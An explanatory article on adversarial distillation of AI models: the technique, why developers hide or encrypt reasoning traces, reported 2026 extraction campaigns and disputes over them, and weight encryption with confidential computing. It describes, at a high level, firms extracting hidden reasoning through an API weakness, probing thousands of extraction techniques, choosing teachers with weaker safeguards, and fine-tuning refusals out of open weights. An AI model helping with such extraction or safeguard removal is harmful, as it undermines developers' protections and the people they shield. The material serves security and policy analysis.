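# Encrypting and hiding model weights, outputs and reasoning to prevent distillation

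## Distillation, model weights and hidden reasoning

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), routinely use it to turn a large, expensive model into a small, cheap one. Other firms can also distill a developer's model by sending it many questions and training on the replies. Doing this without the developer's permission, usually against its terms of use, is called adversarial distillation. Frontier developers try to make it harder by hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning, returning it to customers only as a summary or in encrypted form, and by guarding the files that contain the models. How well these measures can work depends on what a copier needs and who else needs the same thing.

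### One question, from request to reply

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for programmers, uses the example of asking a model for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. A customer's program sends the question to the developer's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model and receive answers. Software on the developer's server splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The server picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the computation repeats.

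The weights are the numbers this computation uses. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one question to the next. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh et al., 2026) writes a model as a function $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{1:t})$, which takes the tokens $x_1$ to $x_t$ and gives a probability distribution over the next one, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. Customers don't receive them when the model answers a question. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models. Whoever has a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without asking anyone.

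Before a current model answers that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, it writes out its working, which in outline runs: 1071 is 2 × 462 with 147 left over; 462 is 3 × 147 with 21 left over; 147 is exactly 7 × 21; so the answer is 21. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It consists of ordinary tokens, and it helps because the model computes each new token from the text so far, including the intermediate results it has already written. The trace can be very long on harder questions. OpenAI gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and charges for them as output although the customer cannot read them.

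The customer receives the final answer and sometimes a reasoning summary, which is a shorter account of the model's reasoning. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and on the company's newest models the customer has to ask for it. The customer also receives an encrypted reasoning block, a long string of apparently random characters that holds the full trace in a form only the developer's servers can read. The customer's program stores this block. If the customer then asks for the least common multiple of the same two numbers, the program sends back the whole conversation, including the block. The server decrypts the block, and the model can continue from its earlier working instead of repeating it.

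### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its original form. Their models sorted pictures and sounds into classes. For each input such a model computes a score $z_i$ for every class $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Suppose the scores for three classes are 10, 5 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%, and a student that tries to match them learns little beyond which class is right. At $T=5$ they are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the student can also learn that the second class is more like the right one than the third is. The probabilities of the wrong classes carry much of what the teacher has learned about how things resemble one another. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a good model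 will very rarely mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it will do so far more often than it mistakes one for a carrot.

In training, teacher and student both run at the same high temperature on the same inputs, and an optimiser adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities $q_i$ close to the teacher's $p_i$. Where the correct class $y$ is known, a small extra term rewards the student for getting it right. The quantity to minimise is then

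$$L = (1-\alpha)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\Big) + \alpha\Big(-\log q_y^{(T=1)}\Big)$$

with a small weight $\alpha$. The factor $T^2$ makes up for the fact that the training signal from the first term shrinks as the temperature rises. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network trained in the usual way made 146 errors. The same network made 74 when it learned from a larger teacher, which itself made 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After one correction to the student's general readiness to answer "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having learned what they look like from the teacher's near misses on other digits.

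A language model is also a classifier, with tokens as its classes, so a student can learn to match the teacher's probabilities at every position in a text. Researchers still use this method, and the student needs only a small part of the distribution. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) found that students trained to match the probabilities of only the teacher's 15 most likely tokens at each position scored within half a percentage point of students that matched the whole vocabulary, on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Developers have these probabilities for their own models, but outsiders usually get only text.

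Text is enough for the second form of distillation, which is plain fine-tuning: further training of an existing model on chosen examples. The distiller collects questions $q_1$ to $q_n$ in the skill to be copied, sends each to the teacher, stores each response $r_i$, throws out the wrong ones where the right answer is known, and trains the student to reproduce the rest token by token. Ma and colleagues write the loss as

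$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|} \log P_S\big(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i, r_i^{(<t)}\big)$$

where $P_S$ is the student's probability for the $t$-th token of the response, given the question and the tokens before it. If the teacher wrote "147" at some point and the student gave that token a probability of 10%, the loss there is $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.3, and training changes the weights so as to bring it down. The two forms are closer than they look. A response is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities, so a student that trains on enough responses is fitting the very distribution that Hinton's method would hand over directly. It just needs more examples.

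For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a reasoning model, the Chinese firm DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing open-weight models of 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights on 800,000 examples, going through the data two or three times. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek found that these students did better than small models it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and earns a reward for success.

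A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, without writing anything for the student to copy, by providing tasks and grading the student's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes customers who had its model Claude grade answers against a rubric, and lists mass-producing new tasks as another aim. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two more uses. A distiller can have the teacher criticise and improve a draft chain of thought. The distiller can also train a third model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and reward the student whenever the third model fails.

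### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

A student that sees only the question about 1071 and 462 and the answer "21" cannot tell which rule connects them, because adding up the digits (1+0+7+1+4+6+2) also gives 21. The student would need more examples to rule out digit addition, whereas the trace rules it out immediately by showing the divisions and remainders.

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, made this intuition into a theorem. Suppose a learner has to choose among many candidate rules and may end up wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of questions. From answers alone it needs a number of examples proportional to $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ measures the size of the set of candidates. From traces it needs a number proportional to $d/I$, where

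$$I = \inf_{h}\big(-\log \Pr[\,h \text{ and the true rule give the same steps and the same answer}\,]\big)$$

and $h$ runs over all candidates that get more than $\varepsilon$ of the answers wrong. If every such candidate differs from the true rule, in its steps or its answer, on at least half of all questions, $I$ is at least 0.69. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the learner then needs about one seventieth as many examples. In its basic form the theorem assumes that the true rule is among the candidates and that each trace records its steps exactly. Real traces are messier than that, so the size of the gain has to come from experiment.

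Three 2026 papers each compare students trained with and without a teacher's reasoning: *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham), *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues) and *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*.

| Work | Student and test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griot and colleagues | 9 billion weights; maths, science, medicine and general questions | 78.1% | 86.2% |
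| Allouah and colleagues | 3 billion weights; school word problems (GSM8K) | 3.4% | 52–55% |
| Allouah and colleagues | 3 billion weights; competition maths (MATH) | 11.3% | 12–16% |
| *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* | 9 billion weights; tasks on websites (WebArena) | 33.6% | 41.5% |

Including reasoning in the training data helps in every comparison, by between one and fifty points. The gain on school word problems is probably so large because the small student model can solve them when it writes out the steps, but almost never without them. Competition problems are hard for it either way. Training on answers alone can also be fragile. When Griot and colleagues trained all the student's weights instead of a small added set, the answers-only student's score fell to 55.0%, and nearly all its replies ran until they hit the length limit.

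The form of the reasoning also matters. Griot and colleagues had other models rewrite the traces at about a seventh and a twelfth of their length, and the student still reached 83.0% and 81.5%. Simple truncation did much worse in the web experiment, where cutting off each passage of reasoning after 500 characters reduced the student's score to 31.0%, lower than with no reasoning. Data from Google's Gemini 3 Pro at a high reasoning setting produced an even weaker student, at 24.4%. The extra reasoning had not lengthened the visible traces, which are the only part a student can learn from.

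### Theft, permission and the cases in between

Hinton and colleagues suggested thinking of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, separate from the particular values of its weights. Distillation trains a student model to approximate that mapping without access to the teacher's weight file, whereas a thief who copies the file has the complete model and can run it immediately. The student has its own weights, often far fewer than the teacher's, and the distiller's questions, budget and computers limit how closely it can approximate the teacher.

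Distillation is adversarial when it is done without permission, though the technique may be the same as in authorised distillation. DeepSeek's six students were clearly authorised, because the firm trained them on its own model's outputs, and anyone may download their weights. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation within a company or under a permissive licence as authorised, and notes that an authorised distiller may also have access to the teacher's full probabilities and internal activations.

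A university student who fine-tunes a small model for a class project, using a few hundred of her own saved chats with a commercial assistant, is doing what a rival would do on a tiny scale. Whether this counts as adversarial depends on the wording of the terms of use, which commonly forbid using outputs to build competing models, and her project doesn't compete with anyone. Academic research can come closer to adversarial distillation. Allouah and colleagues trained a small student model on reasoning text from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to find out how much such text gives away.

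The clearest case of misuse is a rival that hides its identity. Anthropic reported that three laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models. The false names and the volume of requests made their purpose clear, which no single request would have done. Anthropic's example of a typical request asks for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, and the company concedes that it may look harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times. If a developer cannot tell a rival from a student by one request, it has to hide the reasoning from both.

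### Encryption and keys

Encryption uses a key, a long secret number, to turn readable text into scrambled text that anyone with the key can quickly turn back. If the cipher is sound, there are too many possible keys for all the world's computers to try. The method can be public, so secrecy depends on who holds the key. Usually two parties share a key to keep outsiders from reading their messages. Encrypted reasoning is unusual because the developer's servers both scramble and unscramble the text, while the customer carries it between them but can't read it.

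With some ciphers, a person who cannot read an encrypted text can still alter it, and the receiver will decrypt the altered version without noticing. Authenticated encryption detects such changes with a tag, a short code computed from the encrypted text and the key. When the text comes back, the server recomputes the code and rejects the text if the two codes differ, as they will if even one character has changed. Anthropic's blocks both hide the reasoning and let the API detect tampering. The encrypted reasoning is in a field called "signature", which the API uses to check that Claude produced the block.

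A valid authentication tag shows that an encrypted block is genuine, but not that it belongs in the conversation where it appears. For that, a developer needs binding, which ties the block to one conversation, account or model so that the server rejects it anywhere else. Encryption also cannot protect the trace while the model is using it, because a language model in ordinary service cannot work on encrypted text. The server has to decrypt the trace first, which exposes the plain text to a model that takes instructions from the customer.

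### Weights, answers and reasoning

A developer has to protect its model's weights, outputs and reasoning, which differ in who must be able to read them. Nobody outside the company needs the weights, because customers can get answers without them. A developer that does not publish its model can therefore keep the weights as secret as its security allows.

Unlike weights and reasoning traces, answers can't be hidden from the customer, who has paid to read them. Anyone who can read an answer can save it and train a model on it. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the copier is a customer or poses as one. Grades and newly written tasks are also answers in this sense, so they can be used for training even if the reasoning trace is hidden. The developer can only alter the answers to make them less useful for training, or stop answering customers it suspects of copying.

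Reasoning lies in between. The model needs it while working on a question and often in later turns, but the customer can frequently do without it, so the developer can hide it. Hiding it is worthwhile because a student model can learn from it; Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* gives distillation as the reason for encrypting it. The line between reasoning and answer is not fixed, though. One customer may want only the number 21, while a pupil learning the method or an engineer checking the result wants the steps. In Anthropic's own example, the visible answer names the Euclidean algorithm and describes it as repeated division with remainders, so a copier gets that much of the method however well the developer has encrypted the trace.

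## Why developers hide their models' reasoning

### OpenAI's reasons in 2024

OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included the model's full reasoning traces on several difficult problems, but customers would see only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI said it decided this after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option to monitor the model's reasoning.

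OpenAI explained only one of its reasons for hiding the reasoning trace at length, which was monitoring. A developer can read a trace to check, for example, whether the model is trying to manipulate the user. If OpenAI trained the trace to please customers or comply with company policy, the model could learn to write acceptable reasoning whatever it went on to do, and the trace would no longer be useful as evidence. OpenAI therefore leaves the trace untrained, and hides it from customers because it may contain things the company does not want them to read.

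That is a good reason not to train the trace but a weaker reason to hide it, because OpenAI can monitor a trace that the customer also reads. Hiding the trace probably helps indirectly, since complaints about ugly or alarming traces would push a developer to tidy them up. As for user experience, DeepSeek's chatbot showed its reasoning in January 2025, and Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story* called the decision "a surprise hit".

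OpenAI did not explain what it meant by "competitive advantage." In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison, who was unhappy with the decision, took it to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to train on reasoning it had paid to develop. Developers have since become more open about this motive, and Anthropic now says it encrypts reasoning to prevent distillation. Google at first showed the reasoning traces of its Gemini models but later hid them. It likely did so for fear of distillation, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 Interconnects essay by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI.

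### Lost investment

Training a model to reason well takes a great deal of computing, but a copier who can read the model's reasoning traces can buy them by the token and train on them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on 6.4 billion tokens. Anthropic's Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), so that many tokens from Fable would cost about $320,000. By comparison, *Adversarial Distillation*, a June 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the cost of a leading model's training run at hundreds of millions of dollars.

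The comparison overstates the saving, because the copier still has to train the underlying model and do its own reinforcement learning. But even an incomplete copy can take customers away. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued in an April 2026 memo that copiers can sell products that appear to match the original on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He conceded that the copies cannot replicate the full capabilities of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

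Chinese models undercut American ones, but distillation can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese models' own prices differ by a factor of seventeen. Output that costs $50 from the American model Fable costs $15 from Kimi K3, made by the Chinese firm Moonshot, and 87 cents from V4, made by DeepSeek, another Chinese firm.

### Whether safeguards survive copying

Anthropic and other developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons, and run classifiers that block others. They argue that a model distilled from theirs will have the skills without these protections. The Frontier Model Forum states, without giving measurements, that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn little or none of the teacher's safety training.

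The way fine-tuning works makes the claim plausible. A student learns from the examples it is given, and a million answers to programming tasks will include very few refusals. The classifiers are separate programs on the developer's servers, so a student cannot learn them from the teacher's text. A student trained without refusals has no safeguards to remove, although Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. A distiller who wanted the student to learn refusals could send the teacher harmful requests and train on the replies.

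In its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic said it had found in its own research that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. General reasoning carries over from one subject to another. If the finding holds, a developer cannot keep these abilities from a student simply by having its model refuse to discuss the dangerous subjects. Anthropic gave no figures or experimental details, so the size of the effect is unknown outside the company.

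Reported cases give mixed signs about whether a developer that distills another company's model would add safeguards of its own. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics. DeepSeek evidently does shape what its models will discuss, but avoiding political topics does not protect against bioweapons. The Chinese firm Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, directly sought cyber skills before it released its GLM 5.3 model. Its researchers turned public records of software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system. According to Anthropic, they first tried to distill Fable's solutions but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. They then used another American developer's top model to solve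 the challenges and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers, because they judged both models' safeguards to be weaker.

Zhipu's choice of teacher shows that safeguards on a model in use can keep others from copying a skill. It doesn't show what limits Zhipu put on its own model. Finding out would require sending the same harmful requests to teacher and student and comparing how often each refuses. Even a high refusal rate would offer little assurance for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the refusals away.

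A firm that reached the same level of capability without distillation would release its model with the same safeguards, or lack of them. The harm from distillation is therefore the time it saves the firm, which depends on how much distillation contributes.

### National security

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. CNAS argues that distillation weakens these controls because the teacher model runs in American data centres, so a Chinese firm can keep its own scarce chips for other work. Developers' spending on protecting their weights does nothing to stop distillation. Anthropic adds that observers wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the chip controls have failed, when much of that progress depends on skills extracted from American models. Anthropic has long supported the controls, and it also sells models that compete with the Chinese ones.

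CNAS supports the military side of the argument with cases such as Unit 61716, the Chinese army's psychological warfare unit for Taiwan, which has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. The case shows that the army uses Chinese models, but CNAS does not estimate whether the army's model would have been noticeably worse without distillation.

Lambert, in Interconnects, agrees that distillation is a substitute for chips. He says getting access to a banned API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors and setting them up, and notes that American researchers with little hardware use APIs in the same way. But he draws the opposite conclusion about policy. He thinks fully restricting distillation is almost impossible and restricting chip sales would do far more.

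Some of the security problems in Anthropic's September report have little to do with distillation. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. One of these customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, asked for an analysis of camera footage of a single person in Chengdu. Hiding Claude's reasoning could not have prevented this, because the customer only needed the answer.

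### The campaigns reported in 2026

All these reasons assume that rivals are copying. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying after the release of R1 in early 2025, and Google and Anthropic published their own reports in February 2026. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to extract Gemini's reasoning, but did not name who was behind it. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it added figures for five firms.

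| Firm | Anthropic's report | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets or uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | February | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | September (May–July) | over 151 million | reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
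| Moonshot | September (May–July) | over 23 million | reasoning traces, answers for its own customers |
| DeepSeek | September (14 days in July) | over 12.1 million | reasoning traces, answers for its own customers |
| Zhipu | September (17 days in June and July) | over 3.4 million | cleaning reasoning traces, grading, cyber skills |
| Xiaomi | September (20 days in March and April) | over 400,000 | replaying its own customers' coding sessions |

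The September figures total about 190 million exchanges, almost twelve times the February total, but they cover a different period and different kinds of work. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already extracted, and some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's were ordinary customer requests that the firms passed on. Alibaba's count still grew sharply. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported for Reuters on a June letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, more than 120 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges came after 5 June. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

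Other firms' efforts to extract Claude's reasoning suggest that they need it, which gives developers a reason to hide it. Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning in the visible answer and used the text to train its Qwen models, according to Anthropic. Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered reasoning that Anthropic had hidden, by exploiting a weakness in how its API handled the encrypted reasoning. An unnamed firm sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

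Anthropic named two more firms without giving counts. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to run a service that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that the service's purpose was to collect the exchanges.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (AA26-251A). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

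### How the accusers identified the firms

In its February report, Anthropic attributed the campaigns using network addresses, data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic said it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

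The claims are specific, and several independent signs pointing to one firm would make a strong case. But Anthropic only described the evidence and didn't publish the logs, account names or network addresses, so readers have to trust a company that competes with the firms it accuses. The September report has the same gap. For a network of fake dating apps, it lists web domains and a network address that outsiders could look up, but it gives no such list for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic has understandable reasons to withhold the logs, which would show distillers how it detects them and expose people whose private conversations the firms had fed into Claude.

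The government advisory offers little independent confirmation, because it gives outsiders even less evidence to check. Its entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models each firm copied and the skills it took, without explaining how NSA, CISA and FBI know. The DeepSeek entry cannot be right as written. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1 to early 2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The Moonshot list also includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's own open-weight models. Errors like these don't clear the firms, but they make the advisory too unreliable to stand in for evidence.

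### The denials

DeepSeek answered the original accusation in 2025, in the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper and its accompanying documents. It said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some AI-written text. The reply covers only R1, not the later campaigns. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a rebuttal and notes that the allegations then resurfaced.

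The state-run Global Times covered Anthropic's June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). It quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry, who said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when the article was published.

The Chinese government first replied in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. The Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, an annotated translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In September the ministry called the joint advisory groundless and said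 it reflected American "anxiety and double standards", as KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* reported. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited Chinese progress to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. None of these replies addressed particular accounts or dates, which would have been hard because American officials have not published any.

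Some researchers outside the Chinese government were also unconvinced by the US claims about K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that some experts pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation and others stressed the model's own technical innovations.

### How much distillation contributes

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese firms' AI development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is evidence of effort, but a firm might send millions of requests for a modest gain if the requests are cheap.

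CNAS makes a more careful case, starting from Lambert's estimate that the exchanges in Anthropic's February report held 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. CNAS argues that even divided among three firms, this exceeds the 6.4 billion tokens of R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". But the firms' shares were unequal. On the same assumption, MiniMax collected 130 to 325 billion tokens, 20 to 50 times as much as R1's data, and Moonshot collected 34 to 85 billion. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.75 billion, less than R1's data. Lambert expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model. The September count for DeepSeek is about eighty times higher, so his judgement may not apply to later models.

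CNAS also argues that copying on this scale would be "a remarkable strategic error" for such skilled firms in a fierce market if it did not benefit them. It cites a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts". It also notes that China has few counterparts to the American firms that sell expert-written training data, so Chinese developers may be getting such data from American models instead. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a post on the investor's blog Interconnected, replies that a data industry is easy to enter and would grow in China if there were demand. Its author expects the end of distillation to be a temporary setback, worst for independent firms, which lack the user data that Xiaomi and ByteDance have.

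Nobody has directly measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese models' performance. As CNAS acknowledges, that would take two training runs of the same model, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles, which could be because they copied the skills that are easiest to copy or because their makers spent limited resources on the skills customers pay for.

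The sceptics mainly argue that in reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts, which a teacher's text cannot replace. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing, so the firm needs its own chips and expertise. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that as developers do more reinforcement learning, a smaller share of performance comes from fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher, and builders of open models have had trouble using the newest models as teachers. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, calls distilled data a fantastic starting point for reasoning but considers it far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

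Small-scale experiments support both parts of that view. Javaheri and colleagues trained a range of open-weight models on the same mathematics questions, using either distillation or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy in all but one case. For models of up to 3 billion weights, they also tried distillation followed by reinforcement learning, and the combination did best.

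Distillation can help reinforcement learning get started by giving it more successful attempts to reward. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 1,000 attempts. If training allows 16 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 1.6%, so there is usually nothing to reward. If distillation raises the success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 56%. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation did more than reinforcement learning to raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was right, even where it did less to improve accuracy on a single attempt.

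Distillation probably helps a firm most when it is new to a subject, and less once it can already solve some of the problems. Lambert says copying would be very useful in research-level physics, for example, where American models are far ahead. He doubts that distillation explains K3. The agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect because it came out too late.

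Lambert doubts that Chinese progress depends on distillation, but he thinks a teacher model's data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning, and that distillers get their useful data by extracting that reasoning. If he is right, hiding it protects the part of the output that matters most to a copier, but would not stop Chinese progress.

### The charge of double standards

Critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy after its February report, because the company had trained its own models on text scraped from the public internet. Authors had also sued Anthropic for allegedly downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models, and in September 2025 it settled for $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic appeared to respond to the critics in a post on X, saying that distillation is legitimate when it follows the rules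 for licensed, open-source technology (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The two cases are legally different. The authors complained of copyright infringement, while Anthropic complains of broken terms of use, false identities and evasion of its ban on customers in China. The cases are morally closer, because in both a company trained a commercial model on work without its owners' consent. The charge weakens Anthropic's claim to sympathy for its lost investment more than it weakens the arguments about safeguards and security, which concern what the copies can do.

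American firms also train on the outputs of Chinese models. Fortune reported that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, released on 15 July 2026. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so Thinking Machines didn't need false accounts to use them. But if Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's answers, some of what Inkling learned may have come indirectly from Claude.

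## What encrypting the weights protects

A developer can encrypt a file of weights like any other file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on one large disk. How much the encryption protects depends on whether the weights are in storage, moving between machines or in use on a chip.

### Weights in storage, in transit and in use

Encrypting stored weights protects them from someone who steals a disk or copies a backup but doesn't have the key. But the developer's systems need the key every time they load the model, so a hacker who takes over an account with access to the key can decrypt the weights.

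Developers also copy weights between data centres. Encrypting the weights in transit protects them from anyone tapping the line, as long as nobody can break the cipher. That became slightly less certain in December 2026, when unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems used to encrypt information online, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The companies did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect any link that carries weights. An eavesdropper could also record a transfer now and decrypt it years later, but by then the model would probably be obsolete.

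Weights are hardest to protect while in use, because an ordinary chip can only multiply by numbers it can read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the operating system, the hypervisor (software that divides one machine among several tenants) and anyone with physical access among those who could read the weights while a model runs on an unprotected server. They could also read the customers' questions and the model's answers.

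### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses features built into the chips to keep the machine's operator from reading what runs on it. On a server with an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, it works roughly like this:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area, or trusted execution environment. It encrypts the area's memory with keys that the operating system and hypervisor never have, and it detects tampering. The GPUs start in a matching confidential mode.
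2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into the protected area and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPUs supply signed reports of their own. This proof of what is running is called attestation.
3. The owner of the weights checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved. If they match, it sends the key for the weights to the protected area. If the operator has changed the program, for instance so that it saves a copy of the weights, the fingerprint is different and the owner keeps the key.
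4. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted link.
5. The GPUs compute with the plain numbers inside the protected boundary. When they exchange data with one another, they encrypt that too.

The extra encryption slows processing, but measurements of how much vary widely. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that Nvidia's H100 chip processed 4–8% less text in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that, on the same type of chip, customers would wait about 21% longer with a small model and 27–30% longer with a larger one. On the newer B200 chip, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with some standard software.

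Asad and Grunseid traced much of this spread to how the software sends work to the GPU. Each instruction from the processor took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. Their test program needed about 181 instructions for each step of text generation. Confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long when the program sent the instructions one at a time, but 4% longer when it bundled them into a single package. Large batches also help, because more customers share the same fixed delay. *EnclaveX* (2026) likewise found that the penalty on Nvidia's H200 shrank as batches and inputs grew.

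Training slowed more, by 10–13% on eight GPUs, because the chips constantly exchange data over encrypted links. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but they compared the two modes on the same machine and also published the unfavourable results. At least for answering customers, speed no longer looks like a good reason to leave weights unprotected.

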